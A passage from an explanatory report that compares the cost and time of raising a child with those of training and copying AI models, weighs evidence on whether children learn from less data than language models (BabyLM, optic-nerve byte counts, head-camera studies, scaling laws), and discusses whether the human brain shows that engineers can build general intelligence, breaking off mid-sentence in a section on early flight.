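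A company's yearly spending gives a better idea of what development costs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training. The cost of developing one model is somewhere between $490 million, which leaves out the experiments, and that $4.1 billion, which paid for several models.

No official figure for raising a child is as recent. The US Department of Agriculture's last full estimate, for children born in 2015, was that a middle-income married couple would spend $233,610 by the child's eighteenth birthday, or a bit over $300,000 at today's prices. American public schools spend very roughly $17,000 per pupil each year, so thirteen years of school add about $220,000.

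Neither number includes the parents' time. If parents put in 20 hours a week for 18 years, and an hour is worth $20, their time comes to about $374,000. Both inputs are guesses, and 20 hours a week is far too low for a toddler. Altogether, an American upbringing costs something like $900,000 before university, and in most of the world it costs far less.

On these figures, Grok 4's final run cost about as much as raising 540 children, and Anthropic's training budget for 2025 would have paid for raising about 4,500. The gap is narrower than it was for food energy because raising a child takes a lot of human labour, which is expensive, while electricity is cheap. It is still large enough that having a child is the better choice for anyone who wants exactly one more capable adult.

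### The next one

A second child costs nearly as much as the first. Parents can reuse a cot and put two children in one bedroom, and the Department of Agriculture found that families with three or more children spent about a quarter less on each. But someone still has to teach the second child to read from the beginning, even if the first already reads well.

A second copy of a model already has everything the original learnt, so its owner pays only to run it. That isn't free. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes in its main memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill 13 of them, and at $2 per chip they would cost $26 an hour, which is more than many people earn. Batching changes the picture again. If the 13 chips handle 25 requests at once, each costs about $1 an hour. (The 25 is an assumption. The real number depends on the model and on how long users will wait.)

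The cost per copy is therefore

$$\frac{F}{n} + r$$

where $F$ is the cost of producing the first model, $n$ is the number of copies and $r$ is the cost of running one. With $F$ at $490 million, a single copy has to bear all of it. At 540 copies the first term is about $900,000, the price of an upbringing, and at 100,000 copies it is $4,900. If the developer spent $4.1 billion on the model instead, 100,000 copies would bring it down to $41,000. For a person, by contrast, most of the cost is in $r$.

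Running costs have also been falling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

Copying has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. A developer often replaces a model within a year or two and has to recover $F$ in that time, whereas an adult may work for forty years and get better at the job. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. The calculation also applies only if the copy can do the work. A hospital that is short of nurses needs someone to lift patients, which chatbots can't do.

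### Time

Raising a person takes twenty years, but a vast number of people are raised at the same time. About 130 million babies are born each year, and well over 100 million people turn 20.

A training run takes weeks or months. If xAI had used 200,000 H100s continuously, the 246 million chip-hours for Grok 4 would have taken 51 days. The research beforehand takes longer. Once the model is trained, a company can start new copies as fast as it can load the parameters onto chips. It can also apply a single improvement to every copy, while a country that changes how it trains accountants has to wait for the next class to graduate.

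Chips and electricity limit the number of copies. On Epoch's assumptions about power, each set of 13 H100s draws about 17 kilowatts, so 10 gigawatts would run about 600,000 sets. If each set handles 25 requests at once, and each request counts as a copy, that makes 15 million copies. Ostrovsky puts AI's total demand in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, but companies need part of that for research and training. Copies don't sleep and they write much faster than people, so 15 million of them might produce as much text as a far larger number of workers. Still, the world has billions of working adults, and the engineering route could not run that many copies today, even if each were as capable as a person.

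### What a childhood is for

Parents generally value a childhood for its own sake, while all of these calculations treat it only as the cost of producing an adult. Housing and food make up nearly half of the Department of Agriculture's estimate, and a child needs both whether or not she ever has a job. Much of the money and most of the parents' time go towards giving someone a decent childhood, which is worth having even if the person dies at 19 and never earns anything. A training run has no comparable purpose beyond producing the model.

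This is why Landymore's objection has some force, even though it doesn't change the calculations. If a model takes over an accountant's work, the accountant still eats and heats her home. The model's energy use is added to hers, so her 73 watt-hours per answer can't be counted as a saving.

Parents and taxpayers have already paid the $900,000 it took to raise a 25-year-old, so an employer deciding whether to hire her compares only her wage with the price of running a model. AI companies, however, have to recover their training costs from customers or investors. Nobody owns the 25-year-old, either. Her parents can't copy her or sell her skills, and she is free to choose a different career from the one they spent twenty years and all that money preparing her for.

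## Do children learn from less data than machines?

By the age of 12, a child has heard or read about 100 million words. Developers train a frontier language model on tens of trillions of tokens, roughly 200,000 times as much language. So children seem to have far better sample efficiency, meaning that they learn more from a given amount of experience. But this comparison counts only language, and a child also spends those twelve years looking at things, climbing on them and dropping them.

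### Counting words

One hundred million words is a generous estimate of how much language a child hears in early childhood. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay attacking the hype around AI, gets 105 million by assuming 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day, for four years. Nobody talks to a toddler that much, and the essay estimates that the real number is at most a tenth of that. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the report on a 2023 competition, estimated that language models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as children hear. Training corpora have grown a lot since.

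The essay concludes that a system this bad at learning isn't a general intelligence. The definition used here also requires learning, so this would be a serious objection if words were the right thing to count.

### Counting what reaches the eyes

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta and now heads a company called AMI Labs, counts bytes instead. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, starts from the 16,000 hours that a child spends awake in the first four years. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and he assumes that each carries one byte a second:

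$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \times 10^6 \text{ bytes/s} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

He estimates that a language model is trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read that much text. By this count, a four-year-old has received slightly more data than the model.

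Two years earlier, in *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) gave the child a much bigger lead, with 50 times as much data as the language model. He assumed that each optic nerve fibre carried ten bytes a second and that the model trained on only 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each. The later, lower rate for the eye is probably closer to the truth. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or roughly ten bits (just over one byte) per fibre.

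Raw bytes are a crude measure because both streams contain a lot of repetition. A token takes up about 24 bits on LeCun's figures, but much of it is predictable from the preceding text, so it carries perhaps four bits of new information. If we count text that way and use Koch's rate for vision, with an allowance for the overlap between the two eyes, the four-year-old has received about six times as much data as the language model. But the visual figure still includes repetition, such as the same wall counted again every second the child looks at it. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how large the figure would be without it.

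In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that our senses gather about a billion bits a second, while our behaviour runs at about ten. Their sensory figure is much higher than LeCun's mainly because it describes the signal in the sense organs before the retina compresses it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains the ten bits as the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second. When someone types, this measure counts which key they press but not how hard they press it. Twenty years of waking life is about $4 \times 10^8$ seconds, so at these rates a person would take in about $4 \times 10^{17}$ bits through the senses and produce about $4 \times 10^9$ bits of behaviour.

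| Quantity | Person | Language model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, to age 12 | $10^8$ | $2 \times 10^{13}$ | Model has 200,000 times more |
| Optic nerve, to age 4 (LeCun, 2024) | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ bytes | $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes | Child has over 50 times more |
| Optic nerve, to age 4 (LeCun, 2026) | $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes | $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes | About equal |
| Sense organs, 20 years | $4 \times 10^{17}$ bits | $7 \times 10^{14}$ bits | Person has over 500 times more |
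| Behaviour, 20 years | $4 \times 10^9$ bits | $7 \times 10^{14}$ bits | Model has 180,000 times more |

The conclusion depends heavily on which row is used. The last row is the least useful for this question because it measures what people do during a task, not what they learn. A toddler who watches a ball roll under the sofa learns something without doing anything that this row would count.

### Blind children and a million hours of video

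Steven Byrnes, who holds that most of the cortex learns from scratch, has a good objection to measuring children's learning data in bytes. By his rough estimate, more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain is visual. Yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight, and he says the same of deafblind people. If the volume of sensory data explained human intelligence, losing nearly all of it should impair people far more.

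Helen Keller, Turing's deafblind example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and she learnt language only after a teacher found a way to reach her through touch. Congenital blindness is cleaner evidence, but even 1% of LeCun's figure is about $10^{12}$ bytes, well over a thousand times the size of 100 million words of text. A blind child also handles objects, bumps into furniture and asks questions. Byrnes's objection therefore counts against the claim that children need a huge quantity of data, but it doesn't show that they could do without any experience of the physical world.

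Engineers have also tried giving machines more to watch. LeCun describes in his slides V-JEPA 2, which learnt from a million hours of video, as much as 60 four-year-olds have seen while awake. He presents it as having some common sense about how objects behave, but in the same lecture he complains that no robot can clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can. More data alone evidently isn't enough for a machine either, at least with present methods.

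One difference is that children choose much of their data. Discussing curiosity in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with Manyika (2026), LeCun describes eight-month-olds in high chairs who systematically throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall. A baby who has seen enough things fall can move on to something else, and a helium balloon will fascinate her because it doesn't fall. In pre-training, a language model gets whatever text comes next, even if it already predicts that sort of text well.

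### Language models on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests the comparison more directly by giving machines about as many words as a child gets. Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the track, and the organisers score it on a fixed set of tests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes two aims of the challenge: finding cheaper ways to train models, and making models similar enough to children that we can learn something about people from experiments on the models.

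Many of the tests concern grammar. One, called BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In the first round, in 2023, the best of more than 30 entries beat leading large language models on grammar and some other tests of language understanding. Those models had trained on many thousands of times more text, so a machine doesn't need trillions of words to learn English grammar.

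The most successful entries have mostly changed the training task. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner on standard language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next word. The winning entry also adjusted which words were hidden as training went on. Other strong entries combined masked and next-word prediction.

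Imitating how children learn has worked less well. *The BabyLM Challenge*, an article in The Transmitter by a participant in the 2024 round, reports some benefit from borrowing patterns of human language learning and from recombining the data in new ways. But training on the easy texts first, probably the most obvious way to imitate a childhood, made little difference in the first round.

The BabyLM contest is also easier for machines than its name suggests. Its rules allow ten passes through the text, whereas a child usually hears a sentence once, and they don't limit the amount of computation used in training. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first English corpora was language a child might plausibly hear or read. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and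 Chinese.

BLiMP also tests far less than what a 12-year-old can do with 100 million words, which includes following an argument, telling a lie and explaining the rules of a game. A high score doesn't show that a model learns grammar as children do, either. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out that models and children differ in the amount, kind and order of their data, and that similar learning curves are only correlational evidence. For stronger evidence, researchers have to change the training and see whether the model's development changes as a theory predicts, and BabyLM's small datasets make such experiments affordable.

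### One child's video

Text leaves out what a child was looking at when she heard the words. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tried to restore some of that information with 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head, at intervals, between the ages of six months and two years. The video covers about 1% of his waking life then.

They took 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from this, and trained a network to give a frame and an utterance similar internal codes if they had occurred together and different codes otherwise. Then they gave the network a word and four pictures and checked which picture it matched to the word. It was correct about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67% on the same test.

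That is impressive for 61 hours, but the test covered 22 words for visible things and used frames from the same child's surroundings. On photographs of unfamiliar objects against a plain background, the score fell to about 35%. The researchers also gave the network written transcripts, so it didn't have to separate speech into words, as a baby must. The experiment shows that a fairly generic learner can pick up some nouns from a child's experience without any built-in knowledge of how words work, but it doesn't show whether this child learnt them that way.

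Later work suggests that models improve with more video from children, but slowly. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained vision models on up to 200 hours of video from one child, and the best reached about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The BabyView project, led by Bria Long, collected 493 hours from children aged six months to five years. Its models improved with more video but remained worse than models trained on curated data, especially at vision. If children's data were unusually good for teaching, one would expect the models trained on it to do better than the others. Perhaps the data is unusually good only for a learner who can decide where to look.

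### What people bring to a new task

Some people argue that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. The fullest recent version of this argument, from 2026, attributes the gap to what people already know when they start a task, their ability to practise in imagination, and the size of the brain. It concludes that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, isn't missing any major ingredient.

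Driving is a favourite example on the other side. LeCun points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion with its system switched on. But the teenager has already spent 17 years learning that solid objects don't pass through each other and that a child may follow a ball into the road. Those years correspond to pre-training in machine learning, and the 20 hours are only the last step.

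Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a simple video game with platforms, ladders, spikes and a key, which people finished in under two minutes. They then made versions that removed familiar cues. One replaced the meaningful objects with plain blocks, another hid which surfaces would bear weight, and another rotated the game 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways. Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, people took more than 20 minutes, and many moved almost at random and relied on memorising what had worked.

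The researchers also tested an artificial agent that learns by trial and error and seeks out surprises. Hiding the meaning of objects hardly affected it, because it had no prior knowledge that spikes are bad. It did learn more slowly when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. So people's speed at the ordinary game comes largely from their priors. Even in the hardest version, human players knew that objects persist and that actions have effects.

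Prior knowledge can also help machines learn faster. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues wrote assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program by hand, and it learnt a range of simple video games about as fast as people do. Once trained, a good language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after a single example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual. It is sample-efficient on such tasks, but only after an expensive pre-training run.

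This explains a lot about driving and video games, but not how the child acquired the priors, unless evolution supplied them. The earlier discussion of the genome left open how much of the cortex's knowledge is innate. A 12-year-old's 100 million words already include everything she has heard since birth, so there is no earlier language to add to the count.

### Practising in imagination

A learner can get more out of each experience by building a world model, which predicts what will happen after a given action. The learner can then try actions in the model without taking them in reality. Researchers call this model-based learning.

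Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap described in 2025, learnt Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and by practising inside its own predictions, without playing the actual game. It could then collect diamonds, which takes thousands of correct decisions in sequence. It did better than an earlier system that imitated human players, and used a hundredth as much data. Dreamer 4 could learn most of what actions do from 100 hours of recordings that included the players' key presses and mouse movements, and the rest from plain video.

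EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines a learnt model with a search through possible moves. On 26 old Atari games, with about two hours of play on each, its average score was 2.43 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. A few very high scores raised the average, and the median was 1.29. It beat the human score on 15 games. On Asterix it scored 62,000 to the human's 8,500. On Private Eye, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scored 100 to the 70,000 of the human tester, who already knew about everyday objects such as doors.

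Byrnes doesn't think such results settle the comparison. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, trained on some 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 of those games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. People also rehearse things in their heads, but they mostly stop paying attention to the world while they do it, so rehearsing doesn't give them more hours in which to learn.

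I think whether to count Dreamer 4's simulated experience depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company with plenty of chips and little data should count only the real experience. But anyone who wants to know whether brains and machines learn in the same way should include the simulated experience too, which makes Dreamer 4 less efficient than its real experience alone suggests.

### Would a bigger network close the gap?

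If each of the brain's 150 trillion synapses is roughly equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 150 times the size of a model with a trillion parameters. Larger models need less data to reach the same error, so size might explain why a child can learn from so few words.

A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and data, can test this. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla:

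$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, the prediction error described earlier, measured in nats. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants didn't fit the original data well. Their corrected values are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $a = 0.348$ and $b = 0.366$.

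Since the formula adds the terms, no increase in $N$ can reduce the term for data. At 100 million tokens that term is

$$\frac{2085}{(10^8)^{0.366}} \approx 2.5 \text{ nats}$$

and it stays there however large the network is. The table compares a brain-sized network on a child's ration with some other combinations:

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
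| 150 trillion | 100 million | 0.01 | 2.47 | 4.29 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.87 |
| 150 trillion | 4 trillion | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.87 |

An error of 4.29 nats corresponds to choosing among about 73 equally likely tokens. The small model in the second row reduces that number to 13. In the last two rows, a brain-sized network would match the trillion-parameter model with about 4 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion. The extra size therefore reduces the data needed roughly sevenfold, while the child's advantage in words is around 200,000-fold. So size alone doesn't explain how a child could learn language from text.

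This applies the formula far outside the range of the original experiments, which used models of up to about 16 billion parameters and at least 5 billion tokens. The first row has nearly 10,000 times as many parameters as the largest of those models and a fiftieth of the smallest amount of data. The formula also assumes that the model sees each token about once, whereas BabyLM entrants benefit from repetition. A synapse may be equivalent to more or less than one parameter, but this hardly affects the result when the data term is fixed.

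A more basic problem is that $L$ measures how well a model predicts text, mostly from the internet. A 12-year-old speaks perfectly well but would be terrible at that, because she doesn't know, for example, how software licences are usually worded. The BabyLM results suggest that a model can learn grammar from much less data than it needs to reach a low $L$. The constants also describe one family of networks trained in one way, and a better learning method could have a smaller $B$ or a larger $b$. Byrnes and his opponents disagree about whether such a method is possible.

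### Is a learning algorithm missing?

Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with Waymo's mileage is unfair. In his fairer comparison, any existing general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in simulated worlds, with all the videos and books it can use, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He argues that if this could teach an existing algorithm to drive as well as a person, somebody would already have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. He concludes that brains can do something that no current algorithm can, even with equal data.

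Defenders of the 2026 case reply that the finished network wouldn't fit in the car. Tesla's widely used onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses. One defender estimates a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a human.

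The reply about memory seems weak to me. It explains why Tesla doesn't sell such a system, but a laboratory could run the large network in a data centre and have it drive a simulated car, or a real one on a test track. Nobody appears to have shown this. The cost might be too high for now, in which case the argument about size would still hold, but Byrnes doubts that too.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The defenders admit that some ideas are missing, particularly on how to train a world model that carries over to new situations and keeps learning after training. They think these ideas will resemble existing methods and that the main work will be combining and scaling them. Byrnes expects the missing ideas to be less familiar. He agrees that the view of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent but thinks it is wrong, partly because cortical circuits look nothing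 like a language model's layers and because brains learn continuously.

Some evidence suggests that developers could use data more efficiently with the methods they have. They have had little reason to economise on text while new text was easy to get. Repeating the same data up to four times works nearly as well as having four times as much new data. In 2026 Lee and colleagues briefly trained a language model on moving patterns generated by simple random rules before training it on text, and it then learnt from text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. The patterns contained no facts or words, so the model seems to have acquired something like a useful prior. In 2025 Yang and colleagues had a model write new documents related to the ones it was training on, which gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times more real text. Even together, gains of this size fall far short of a factor of 200,000,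 but they show that the present gap isn't a fixed property of neural networks.

I think priors account for most of the difference on driving and video games, but something else is needed to explain the difference on language. It could be the rest of a child's experience, innate structure in the brain, or a better way of learning, and the experiments so far can't separate these explanations. BabyLM and the head-camera studies come closest, but they test only a small part of what children learn.

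Poor sample efficiency matters much less to a company when examples are plentiful, because the company can pay for billions of miles of driving once and copy the result into every car. It matters more in work where examples are few and keep changing. A nurse who moves to a new ward learns its routines within weeks from colleagues and a few dozen patients, but a model would have no corpus of trillions of tokens about that ward to learn from.

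## Does the human brain prove that engineers can build general intelligence?

Optimists about the engineering route often call the brain an existence proof. They might mean any of these conclusions:

1. General intelligence is physically possible.
2. Something other than living tissue can have it.
3. People can build it in a reasonable time.

The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible. It also gives some support to the idea that general intelligence could be built from other materials, because neurons appear to work by ordinary chemistry and electricity, and the signals they pass on seem to be what matters. Language models that run on silicon chips and pass professional exams are better, though still limited, evidence for that idea.

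We can infer very little from the brain's existence about how long it would take to build general intelligence, so any predicted date needs further premises. The sun proves that nuclear fusion releases energy, but engineers have been trying to build a fusion power station since the 1950s.

### Chalmers's two arguments

The philosopher David Chalmers set such premises out. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. His emulation argument runs:

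1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine here is any system of parts that interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce how a person behaves. Defeaters are things that stop people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest.

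Critics have attacked each premise. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that the human mind can do things no computer can. Chalmers replies that the artificial system needn't be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on exotic quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers could build a device that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system might behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, as this report does. The remaining objection is that something non-physical influences the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, but doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

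The premise about capacity is the weak one. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that a computer can simulate any physical process as closely as one likes. But simulating every molecule in a brain is infeasible, so the argument depends on how much detail engineers can leave out, which nobody knows.

His evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.
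3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Because engineers have some foresight, they should be able to produce general intelligence much faster than evolution, which has none. Turing hoped for a similar speedup in developing his child machine.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He chose this definition to be conservative, and in 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100. But someone who thinks engineers may need centuries to build it can still accept both arguments. The arguments count against the claim that engineers will never succeed, and the case for the biological route doesn't depend on that claim.

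### Lucky planets

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) describes a further problem with the evolutionary argument. Suppose that intelligence evolves on one in a thousand planets with life, or on only one in $10^{20}$. If the universe is large enough, somebody will exist in either case and find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet. Planets where it failed to do so have no one to report the failure. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain conditions leave anyone to observe it. The paper uses an even more extreme example, one planet in $10^{1000}$.

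Bayes' rule shows what is at stake. For any evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(\text{easy} \mid E)}{P(\text{hard} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{easy})}{P(E \mid \text{hard})}$$

If $E$ is "a planet picked at random has intelligent life", the last fraction is $10^{-3}/10^{-20} = 10^{17}$, which strongly favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. If $E$ is "observers find that intelligence evolved on their own planet", both probabilities are 1, so the evidence favors neither hypothesis.

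Philosophers disagree about how to reason here, and Shulman and Bostrom consider two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should also treat your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

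They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, you were certain to be there given heads and had a 1% chance given tails, so the probability of heads is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.01} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 99\%$$

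Under SIA, you start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people you might be. Learning your room number then cancels this exactly, and you end at 50%.

The same reasoning applies with planets in place of rooms. Under SSA, with intelligent beings as the reference class, everyone lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved here favours neither hypothesis. Under SIA, easy evolution creates $10^{17}$ times as many observers, so its odds rise by the same factor. With Shulman and Bostrom's own larger figure, even if other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still put the odds against it at a trillion to one.

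The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives a lot of confidence without any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that SIA makes you certain that infinitely many observers like you exist, provided you initially gave that a nonzero probability. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, but anyone who doesn't has to look at the evolutionary record.

### Crows, octopuses and locks

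Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry, because otherwise they wouldn't exist to observe it. This selection effect doesn't extend to other branches of the evolutionary tree, so whether anything like intelligence appeared there is evidence of how easily it evolves, even under the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Biologists call it convergent evolution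 when separate lines evolve similar abilities. It suggests that fairly clever animals can evolve from ones with simple nervous systems without extraordinary luck.

It doesn't show that the rest of the way is easy. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from that wormlike ancestor.
- The step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human was the hard one.
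- The ancestor already had an unusually lucky brain design, one that was easy to extend.

A trait that evolved many times may still depend on luck in a shared ancestor. Eyes, for example, developed in many lineages with very different anatomy, but they all use proteins called opsins and the gene PAX6, which the common ancestor already had. Humans may be the reason no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, since we occupy the niche of dominant tool-user and all other hominins are extinct. A crow's brain may also work in a way that doesn't scale, much as a chess program is brilliant at chess and useless for anything else.

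Timing offers another clue. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the expanding sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion more. Call a step in evolution "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps in a row within time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. So among planets that complete them within the habitable period $T$, the share that finish by time $t$ is

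$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

If the Earth had 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion when humans appeared, $t/T$ is 0.8:

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

So there were probably only a handful of hard steps, and the same model implies that at most about one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

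However, the model puts no limit on how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with lock picking. Suppose people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. Among them, a lock that normally takes 100 hours took about as long as one that normally takes one hour, since anyone who needed longer ran out of time. A single step with odds of one in $10^{20}$ would therefore leave the same dates in the fossil record as a much easier one.

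The physicist Brandon Carter drew a gloomier conclusion from the same timing. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would expect to have appeared earlier. The remaining possibility is that it typically takes much longer and we were lucky.

How much evolution's luck matters to engineers depends on which step needed it. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, because computers run on electricity and don't need cells. If it was the design of the first nervous systems, engineers may need luck too. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve, and that SSA gives it perhaps moderate support. Even if that premise is true, we need separate grounds for optimism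 to conclude that engineers can do what evolution did. They could rerun evolution on computers, but unless they made the process vastly more efficient, it would need more computing power than another century of Moore's law would supply.

None of this affects the emulation argument. However lucky evolution was, brains exist now and people can take them apart.

### The "only proven template"

The case for the biological route starts from the premise that the human brain is the only proven template for general intelligence. That premise describes only the record so far. Before 1903, birds, bats and insects were the only proven templates for controlled, powered, heavier-than-air flight, but that was not a reason to pursue flight by breeding larger birds.

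The proven example of general intelligence is a human brain that grew in a womb and then spent about twenty years with people who fed, talked to and taught it. The children in the Bucharest institutions also had human brains, but the lack of such people held back their development.

"Template" is the most doubtful word, because a template is something you can work from. Parents' cells copy a genome, whose rules guide the growth of a child's brain, rather than working from a brain itself. Engineers can't use those rules unless they grow tissue, and they don't understand the finished brain well enough to build another. So the brain is a proven example of general intelligence, but whether it is also a usable template depends on how well people can copy it.

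### Birds and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that many people are wrong to treat the brain's complexity as a reason to expect a long wait for general intelligence. In a debate he imagines, a character called Longs lists things that brains do and artificial networks don't: they learn by a different rule, grow new neurons and reassign tissue after an injury. Kokotajlo then gives Longs a matching speech about birds, which flap, regrow their feathers and respond by instinct to tiny eddies in the air, although aeroplanes flew without doing any of these things.

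He explains that evolution tends to produce complex, mysterious and efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would be good enough for human purposes. The brain would therefore look much as it does whether AI is easy or hard. In Bayes' rule, $P(E \mid \text{easy})$ and $P(E \mid \text{hard})$ are nearly equal, so the brain's complexity is almost no evidence either way. Under SSA, the selection effect similarly makes the brain's existence poor evidence that engineers will succeed soon.

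Kokotajlo also argues, more tentatively, that engine power determined the decade in which people first flew, though insight and experiment determined who did it first. According to data he and an assistant collected, flight arrived at about the time that engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. Shorty expects the size of the network and the length of its training to play the same part in AI, because more of each makes a working design easier to find, just as even a crude machine could fly with engines a hundred times as powerful.

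The crude machine he described would not have worked. He gave it rotors and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady, but a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft, and he later added a correction. This counts slightly against him, because more power would not have fixed the design.

A more serious objection is that success in flight was easy to judge, since anyone watching could see whether a machine stayed up under control. People disagree about what general intelligence is, so developers can't easily tell how close they are to building it.

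Flight also had a usable theory. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* describes how the Wright brothers helped to develop simple models of lift, tested them in wind tunnels and built gliders from the results. The formula that engineers used at the time was

$$L = k \, S \, V^2 \, C_L$$

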